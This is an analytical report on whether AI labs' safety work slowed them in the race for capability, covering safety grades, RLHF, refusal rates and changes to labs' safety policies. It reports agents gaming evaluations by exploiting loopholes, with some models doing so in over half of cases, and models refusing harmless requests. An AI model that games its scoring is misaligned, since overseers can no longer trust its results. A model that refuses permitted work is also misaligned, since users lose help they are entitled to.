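| xAI | Grok 3 | Apr 2025 | 139.1 | 5.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 146.9 | 0.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | Feb 2026 | 152.1 | 4.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | Aug 2026 | 156.2 | 6.3 |

Each company came within about 3 points of the record once and then fell back. By August 2026 all three were 6 to 7.5 points behind, or five to six months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. None of them has held the record, which belonged to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic from GPT-4 to September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took first place with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were at the top of the index when Hong (2026) tested them on office tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

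Meta offered the first LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in June 2023 to complain about the risk of misuse. The next month Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to use. The Llama models became popular with developers, and Meta counted a billion downloads by March 2025.

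Llama 4 disappointed many of those developers a few weeks later. Meta had also entered a specially tuned version in LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, where it came second, but the version that people could download ranked far lower. That June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, closed about half of the gap that Llama 4 had left between Meta and the frontier. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark as available only through Meta's programming interface, which means its weights are not public, but the new staff and the money are likelier reasons for the improvement than the secrecy.

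Meta is the best match for Google among the less cautious developers, since both had enormous advertising revenue and billions of users. Google withheld its chatbot but later set the ECI record twice, while Meta published its models and never set the record. But Google also had DeepMind and its own chips, and one pair of companies isn't enough to establish the effect of caution.

DeepSeek released R1 with open weights on 20 January 2025, 34 days after OpenAI's o1. Its app reached the top of Apple's American download chart within a week, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania then tried 50 harmful requests on R1 and reported that it complied with all of them, but other companies still adopted the model.

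Open-weight models have rarely followed the frontier as closely since R1. A model's lag can be measured as the time between the first public model to reach its score and its own release. By this measure, Llama 3.1-405B was 33 days behind and R1 was 34. DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than seven months behind, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about seven, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, a little over four. The real lag is longer if, as Epoch suspects, developers tune open-weight models to well-known benchmarks more than closed ones.

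xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after its chatbot's account on X had praised Hitler. It published no safety report with the model, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. A short report followed in August. The US Defense Department was not put off. Within a week of the launch it announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling it gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

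When Grok 4 came out, it scored almost 4 points higher than Anthropic's best model, but xAI had a harder time winning customers. Bloomberg reported that xAI's revenue was $107 million in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, a full year's revenue would be less than a tenth of Anthropic's $4.59 billion for 2025.

### Safety grades and capability

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a comparison of more companies. Seven outside reviewers read evidence on 37 indicators, grouped into six areas such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. They graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0. Fortune (2025) reports how the eight companies ranked in the December 2025 edition. Z.ai is the new name of Zhipu, and Mistral is a French developer.

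| Developer | Dec 2025 grade and place | Best ECI then | Jul 2026 grade and score | Best ECI by 3 Jun 2026 | Best ECI by 1 Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (1st) | 150.0 | C+ (2.66) | 157.7 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2nd) | 150.3 | C (2.28) | 161.7 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | C (3rd) | 153.1 | C (2.01) | 154.6 | 157.1 |
| Meta | D (6th) | 133.0 | D+ (1.32) | 152.6 | 155.2 |
| Z.ai | D (5th) | 141.3 | D− (0.88) | 150.9 | 152.0 |
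| Alibaba | D− (8th) | 144.8 | D− (0.87) | 153.6 | 156.4 |
| xAI | D (4th) | 146.9 | F (0.65) | 152.1 | 156.2 |
| DeepSeek | D (7th) | 146.5 | F (0.47) | 149.2 | 155.2 |
| Mistral | not graded | – | F (0.33) | 142.5 | 142.5 |

In both editions, the three companies with the best safety grades also had the three most capable models. Spearman's rank correlation expresses how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies,

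$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The reviewers for the July 2026 edition considered evidence up to 3 June. If each company is ranked by the best model it had released by then, the squared differences in rank add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/720, or 0.90. For the eight companies graded in December 2025, the correlation is 0.71. If nine companies' ranks were random, a correlation at least as strong as 0.90, positive or negative, would occur less than 1% of the time.

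The ranking is the reverse of what we would expect if caution made developers fall behind, but it does not show that safety causes success. None of the 37 indicators measures how long a developer waited before releasing a finished model, so a company can earn a good grade without delaying a release.

Success may also help companies pay for safety work. The indicators include controlled trials of how much a model helps people do harm, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and support for independent safety research. All of these cost money, which the leading companies have. A company with a more capable model also has more reason to test it, since a weak model can't do much damage.

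Companies earn higher grades for disclosure as well as for good practice. The Future of Life Institute sent the companies a questionnaire and counted a reply as one of its indicators. The five companies that replied in 2026 took the top five places. xAI, which had replied before, didn't this time and fell from fourth to seventh. The institute's reviewers also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or a procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release, so its failure to reply can't explain the whole fall. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safeguards or merely says little about them.

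Disclosure alone is not correlated with capability. A separate index by researchers at Stanford and other universities scores companies only on what they publish about their models. IBM, which is far from the frontier, scored 95 out of 100, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored in the middle, and xAI scored 14.

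The correlation is also fragile. When models released up to 1 September 2026 are included, it falls from 0.90 to 0.75, although no grade had changed. Among the six lowest-graded companies it is then only 0.14, so nearly all of the relationship comes from the gap between the top three and the rest, with Mistral last in both grade and capability. DeepSeek ranks above Meta in capability by 0.02 points, and swapping the two would raise the correlation to 0.82.

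The correlation also depends on the choice of companies. The index leaves out Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 scored 157.3, slightly above Google's best model in the September table. If the reviewers had put Moonshot seventh, just below Alibaba, the correlation would have been about 0.65.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. Businesses can adapt its models and add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on those companies' power.

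Part of the grading does put developers of open-weight models at a disadvantage. One indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a developer can hardly do once anyone can download the weights. But a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers, and Mistral received an F for both its safety framework and its governance. Z.ai also releases its main models' weights, and it came fifth, ahead of xAI, whose recent models are closed.

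Tests of the models themselves give Mistral only limited support. The security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents exploited loopholes to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Several open-weight models were among the worst, but two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 50.9% and 62.8% of cases. Google's newest models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page, and an open model from Nvidia was the worst. Open models therefore tended to behave worse before anyone added their own controls, but some closed models were just as bad.

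### The case for moving fast

xAI's progress is still remarkable for a company founded in 2023. Between Grok-2 in December 2024 and Grok 4 seven months later, its score rose by 16 points, about twice the usual pace. For nearly twelve weeks after Grok 4's release, it had a better public model than Google or Anthropic. DeepSeek went from nearly 10 points behind the record to 3 points behind in less than a month.

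Skipping safety tests can explain only a little of this. If an extra month of testing had delayed every Grok model equally, xAI's public score would have been a little over 1 point lower at the usual pace, but it would have risen just as fast. Computing power probably mattered more. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used over seven times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls both figures speculative. DeepSeek had far less computing power and used about a sixteenth as much for V3.2 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, so it must have relied on efficient methods.

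However, a fast follower can gain attention by releasing quickly, even if it doesn't gain a lasting lead. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 days after Grok 4. If xAI had spent another month testing, Grok 4 would have come out 3 points behind the best public model instead of 0.6, and fewer people would have noticed it.

The group near the front also grew in mid-2026. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), only OpenAI and Anthropic had a model that scored 51 or more on its index until June. By 17 July xAI, Meta, Z.ai and Moonshot had one too, and Kimi K3 was in third place, 3 points behind Claude Fable 5. Meanwhile, government restrictions had held back the leaders, a delay that weaker competitors can avoid. OpenAI had initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, and the government had earlier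 asked Anthropic to restrict its strongest models.

ChatGPT remains the best example of a quick release that succeeded. OpenAI launched it with little notice and won a user base that Google, despite its money and reach, has not overtaken. Galactica and Character.AI failed, but a quick release can be worth the risk even if most such releases fail, because the gains from a success can be as large as OpenAI's.

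But most of those users joined after the head start had ended. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million two years later, so roughly seven in eight joined when Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta all had public chatbots. Many probably chose ChatGPT because it was already famous, an advantage of having launched first. OpenAI also kept improving the product and offered much of it for free. Nor was it a careless company by the Future of Life Institute's grades, which placed it second for safety in both editions.

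## Whether safety work was a cost or an advantage

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in a hurry, but the training that made it pleasant to use came largely from researchers trying to make AI safer. Safety work can slow a developer down by taking money, staff and computing power from other projects, or by making a model refuse things customers want, but it can also improve the product. Both effects can occur in a company that releases every model on time, so past delays are a poor measure of either.

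### How RLHF made models more useful

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, used human feedback to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They wanted to give machines goals that people can recognise but can't easily define. For example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip after people compared about 900 pairs of short clips, picking the better attempt in each.

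OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text and so often continued a request instead of answering it. When the researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how they turned GPT-3 into a more useful model, InstructGPT, in three steps.

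First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each request. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons between pairs. The researchers used these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. They fitted the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

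$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Epoch AI uses the same kind of curve for the ECI. An answer that scores 2 points higher than another should win 88% of the time.

In the third step, the model wrote answers to about 31,000 requests and the reward model took the place of the contractors. Training pushed the model towards answers *y* to each request *x* with a high value of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

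Here *π* is the probability the model now gives the answer, and *π*₀ is the probability it gave after the first step. The second term penalises the model for moving far from where it started. Without it, the model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. The researchers found that people liked the results best when *β* was around 0.01 or 0.02, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results.

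The researchers then tested the models on requests from customers whose data they had not used in training. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 first received examples of how to follow instructions. Contractors who had not helped with the training had similar preferences. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, so this extra training was a far cheaper way to please customers than building a larger model.

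InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, but most of its improvement was not in what most people mean by safety. It made up information in 21% of its answers to tasks such as summarising a given text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. It produced no less without that instruction, and more when told to be offensive. The researchers had put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm during training, and InstructGPT gave tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that alignment research can improve a product, but weak evidence that customers want a model that refuses harmful requests.

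OpenAI described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Google had also trained LaMDA on people's ratings, though not with RLHF, and Pichai later admitted that the unreleased model was "a lot more toxic" than Google could accept. If he was right, Google was late partly because its safety methods were not good enough, and better ones might have let it release a chatbot sooner. But no one has published a test comparing LaMDA with the first ChatGPT, and OpenAI had published its training method eight months before ChatGPT appeared.

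### What the training did to test scores

RLHF also made GPT-3 worse at some things. Ouyang and colleagues measured these losses and tried to reduce them by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, tested without worked examples. The benchmarks use different scales, but higher is better on all of them.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with original text mixed in |
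|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Translation from French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Mixing in the old text recovered most of the losses on SQuAD and translation but hardly any on DROP, though the remaining loss on DROP was only about 2 points when the models got worked examples. Mixing in the text also roughly doubled the training time of this step. Ouyang and colleagues thought such losses mattered beyond their own product, because developers have a reason not to use a method that makes models noticeably less capable.

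Larger models seemed to lose less performance from RLHF. In April 2022 Anthropic's researchers reported that RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of their small models but slightly raised those of their large ones. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave the model's average score on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams as 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. RLHF did make GPT-4 worse at judging how likely its answers were to be right.

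The trade-off between safety and capability reappeared in reasoning models. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes tests on open models that had become less safe when developers trained them to reason. Further safety training made them safe again but lowered their scores on three reasoning benchmarks. The size of the loss depended on the training examples. DirectRefusal, a set in which the model refuses almost at once, improved safety more than SafeChain, in which the model reasons at length before giving a safe answer. DirectRefusal also lowered the reasoning scores more.

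Part of the trouble may be that another model or a person usually writes these examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports rewriting them to resemble the model's own output. Compared with ordinary safety training, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for the DirectRefusal set and 21.2% for another set, and the models remained as safe. Ten examples were enough to make a model refuse harmful requests.

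The alignment tax also varies between models that receive similar training. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) used an adjustable setting for alignment strength. At the stronger setting, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.0% to 54.7% on school mathematics problems, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B fell from 82.2% to 65.5%. Both models' truthfulness scores rose by about 5 to 7 points, and their general knowledge scores changed by about 2 points or less.

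Researchers have not eliminated the tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that even the best methods leave a slight loss. In November 2026, *SAVeR$^2$* proposed another method, which selects training problems of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for answers that a program can check.

These experiments used small open models, and the researchers usually added safety training after the original developer had finished. A company that builds safety in throughout training may lose less capability. No frontier developer appears to have published scores for a 2025 or 2026 model with and without safety training, so it is not known how much capability the best current models lose to it.

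### Refusals and Gemini's pictures

Customers are more likely to notice a refusal than a small drop in a benchmark score. Anthropic's early models often refused harmless requests. XSTest, which tests for this fault, includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, refused 35.1% of the harmless questions, according to Anthropic's report on Claude 3. Users on LMArena ranked Claude 2.1 below Claude 2 and the first Claude. Refusals were a common complaint, though they may not have been the only reason for the low ranking.

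Models from less cautious companies also refused harmless requests. Meta gave Llama 2 away to almost anyone, yet XSTest found that the model refused 38% of the harmless questions when it ran with Meta's standard instructions. The problem could be fixed, since Claude 3 Opus wrongly refused only 9% of the harmless questions in March 2024, while setting the ECI record. Anthropic could evidently make a model more capable and also have it refuse less, and much of the earlier disadvantage came from safety training that did not teach models to distinguish dangerous requests from those that merely sounded dangerous.

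Some safeguards outside the model still interrupt legitimate work. Claude Fable 5 used classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests, to detect hacking attempts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it expected the new model's hacking classifiers to intervene 85% less often than those of Fable 5, according to Mint Research (2026). Anthropic let users search source code for security flaws but still restricted requests to break into systems or write attack programs. The expected drop does not show how many of the earlier interventions were mistakes, because a classifier can also intervene less often by missing more attacks. But it suggests that the stricter version was inconvenient enough to be worth changing.

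Google suffered a more public embarrassment on 22 February 2024, when it stopped its image generator from making pictures of people, three weeks after adding it to its chatbot. Users had found that the generator drew America's founders and German soldiers of 1943 as people of several races, and sometimes refused to draw white people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

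Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% the following Monday. Demis Hassabis hoped to restore the feature within weeks, but Google didn't begin to until late August, and at first only for paying customers. In 2022 Google's researchers had warned that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin, so the company was trying to correct a real fault, but it overcorrected and didn't test the result well enough. A slower, staged release might have caught the problem, so the episode is evidence against careless safety work more than against safety work in general.

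### Safety as a selling point

Jack Clark's claim that safer technology makes more money depends on customers paying for safety itself. No published buyer survey or purchasing record appears to separate safety from the quality of the model. A good test would ask buyers to choose between models of equal capability and price but with different safety records. The available evidence mostly shows that customers will pay for a model they consider better.

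Vercel, for example, runs a service that lets software developers switch easily between companies' models. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic took more revenue there than any competitor in July 2026, despite charging more. Since these customers could easily have switched, they must have valued something about Claude, but it could have been the quality of its code rather than its safety. According to Dataconomy's summary, an Anthropic report on how businesses use Claude found that they cared more about what it could do than about its price, but that report did not isolate the effect of safety either.

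Safety may sell better when it protects the buyer. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that keeps its data private and ignores malicious instructions hidden in a document, but much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from designing a weapon, because those mostly benefit other people. Some businesses told Kahn that they preferred Claude because it seemed more secure, which is a form of safety that protects the buyer. Anthropic's founders recognised this difference. Amodei told Perrigo that the company mostly operates like a normal business, but that its legal structure lets it act differently when its work affects people who never agreed to the transaction.

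Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value its shares less. Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading shows no obvious sign of that, but nobody knows what an ordinary company with the same sales would have been worth.

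A reputation for caution can put off some customers and attract others. Anthropic lost military work because of its dispute with the US Defense Department, but the dispute pleased many consumers.

### What safety work takes from other work

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety. For research led by AI, the share was about 12%. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* notes that when work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the true share may be higher. One week is also a small sample, and Anthropic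 chose the week and the categories.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. Epoch AI, using press reports, put Anthropic's spending on model training at $4.1 billion for 2025. The 6% safety share of that is about $250 million, or some 5% of the year's revenue. Even if progress rose in direct proportion to computing power, moving all of that share to capability work would speed Anthropic up by only about 6%, or a little under 1 ECI point a year at the usual pace. That is less than the six weeks of progress it put at risk by delaying its next model. The estimate leaves out the salaries of safety researchers, who could have worked on something else, and any customers lost to refusals.

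Other developers have disclosed fewer comparable figures. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received its share. Counts of published research are weaker evidence. *how much of ai labs research is safety*, a blog analysis, found a clear fall in the safety share of Anthropic's publications, but noted that the company may simply have started publicising its other work more.

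According to the Indian Express, Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that safety research and model development compete for the same limited computing power, money and skilled researchers. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive", said their returns were unclear, and did not disclose how much it spends on them. Anthropic also told investors that it believed the market would reward reliable and trustworthy systems.

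A company selling shares has reasons both to warn of costs and to promise rewards, so neither statement is strong evidence. Zvi thinks the October public version played down how much Anthropic was willing to sacrifice for safety, because the company wanted to look normal. If he is right, safety may cost Anthropic more than investors would infer from that version.

Neglecting safety can also slow a developer down and cost it money. Anthropic warned in the October prospectus that it might discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release and have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports. OpenAI's 11-day pause for security repairs that autumn gives some idea of how disruptive late fixes can be. Earlier work on containing its agents would also have taken researchers away from other projects, but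 OpenAI could have chosen when to do it.

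## Whether developers that kept up stayed cautious

At the end of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were still at or near the frontier, and each had dropped or loosened at least one safety promise. Tegmark concludes that they kept up by giving in to competitive pressure. He is right if competition made them loosen their rules and the looser rules helped them compete. But a company may also drop a rule because it worked badly, a government wanted something else, or it had become too hard to follow.

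### Google after ChatGPT

Google loosened its procedures long before it recovered. In January 2023 The New York Times reported that the company had created a "Green Lane" to speed up fairness and ethics reviews of AI products. Google also planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept in a release. In March two reviewers tried to stop Bard's release because they thought it made false and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, changed their assessment. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added some risks, and that senior managers then decided to release Bard as a limited experiment.

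Competition clearly caused Google to speed up its reviews, but the faster reviews did not cause its recovery. They let Google release a chatbot in March 2023, two years before its models reached first place.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with which Google caught up, fits Tegmark's description more closely. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish safety reports on major new models, and it made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, until mid-April. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini products, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model but considered the release experimental. She also said that Google was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry.

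If Google had waited for the model card, it would have released Gemini 2.5 Pro at about the same time as OpenAI's o3. Because o3 scored higher, Google might never have held the record that spring. Publishing a model card late is a less serious failing than skipping tests, but outsiders could not tell which Google had done. Google later told TIME that it had given Britain's AI Security Institute access to the model only after the public release. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises.

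Google's decision on weapons had a different cause. On 4 February 2025, it removed the promises in its 2018 AI principles not to work on weapons or on surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead, although Google also had rivals for military contracts. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military work a year earlier, and Anthropic and Meta had opened their models to American defence agencies in November 2024. Tegmark told Axios that companies which once broadly prohibited military work had changed completely. Google's change may have won it government customers, but it did not improve Gemini's test scores or its popularity with consumers.

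### OpenAI's shorter tests

OpenAI seems to have cut the time it gave testers even though it never fell far behind. The figures below come from the Financial Times, The Washington Post and METR, and cover different groups of testers.

| Model | Release | Reported time for safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months for one outside tester |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About a week for the main tests of dangerous abilities |
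| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers, about three weeks for METR |

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party for GPT-4o before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The launch was a day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. People who had tested o3 told the Financial Times that OpenAI was hurrying because of competition.

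OpenAI's other explanation is that reasoning methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it built automated tests that could keep up. Small updates do need less testing than a new generation, but o3 was a substantial one, scoring more than 4 ECI points above o1. Automated tests also find only problems that someone has thought to test for. One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities had come to light only after two months.

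OpenAI was also losing the people most likely to object. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control future, more powerful systems, resigned the day after the GPT-4o launch. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a month earlier, told Fortune that August that about 16 employees were working on the long-term safety of AGI, down from about 30. Competition can't explain all the departures. Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, which would have made it hard for him to stay. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so his departure moved some safety expertise to a competitor.

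### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) covers the possibility that another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may "adjust accordingly" the level of safeguards it requires for that capability.

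The framework attaches three conditions. The change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and provide evidence that they are.

If OpenAI kept to these conditions, it could never become the least careful developer. But several developers with the same clause could still lower their standards one after another, each staying slightly more careful than the one below it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and The Decoder pointed out that the new framework came soon after the reports of shorter testing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed outside analysis, argues that the framework commits OpenAI to little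 in any case, because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work and gives almost no detail about the tests.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and each level called for stronger safeguards than the one below. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards were not ready for the next level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

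Anthropic had already considered careless rivals in that first version, and people had good reason to take its pledge to pause as binding. A footnote said that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pledge perhaps its most notable feature.

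Anthropic first qualified this position in October 2024, when it added a footnote saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. This was one of the warnings Karnofsky later pointed to. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still required the company to pause the training of a more capable model until its security was good enough and, as a last resort, to delete the weights of a model it could not protect.

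The version of 24 February 2026 ended the unilateral pledge. Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, call it the policy's most significant update so far in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what Anthropic promises in three situations involving competitors:

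| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and to delay until it can |
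| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still has an appendix on competitors. The appendix's promises of delay apply only to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as those that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The appendix makes no promise for a close race against a careless rival, the situation in Amodei's prisoner's dilemma. If Anthropic goes ahead in that case because others are just as dangerous, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in a risk report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report.

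Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the pledge. Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments had not seemed sensible "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. Anthropic wrote in the policy that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen", which means it dropped the pledge because of a problem it expected, before the pledge had forced it to stop.

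### Rules repaired and rules abandoned

Karnofsky defends Anthropic by arguing that it adapted a policy it had always reserved the right to revise. That description fits some of the changes better than others.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, and it later admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then doubled the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had led to rushed work. This change was reasonable, because less frequent but better tests could catch the same dangers. Anthropic has also replaced fixed lists of safeguards for future models with a general duty to argue that a system is safe. A list written years in advance may well suit the technology badly, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when a company has broken the general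 duty.

The revision of May 2025 is harder to defend. ASL-3 requires protection against people who might steal a model's weights. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from this requirement. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, including any employee who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision in its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). But it took effect on 14 May, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. The timing suggests that Anthropic could not meet the stricter standard before the launch. Competition may have made it unwilling to wait, but the underlying problem was the difficulty of meeting the standard it had set.

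When Anthropic ended its unilateral pledge, its largest change, it changed its mind about what a careful company should do rather than finding a better way to keep the same promise. It may be right that stopping alone would make the world less safe, but it had known in 2023 that a careless rival might undermine its restraint and had decided that this was no excuse. The danger from its own models had not shrunk either. Under the old policy, an AI that could dramatically speed up AI research would have required security strong enough to stop theft by states. Version 3.0 made security of that kind a recommendation for the industry, while Anthropic itself promised ambitious research projects on security.

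Anthropic's models were also getting closer to a capability threshold in the old rules. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, but that this ability was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing that threshold would not by itself have stopped development, because Anthropic already had the security it required, but crossing the next one might have.

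In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to have outsiders review any heavily redacted report on its most capable models. These duties make its decisions easier to criticise but do not require it to stop. After complaints about the new version, Anthropic added in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

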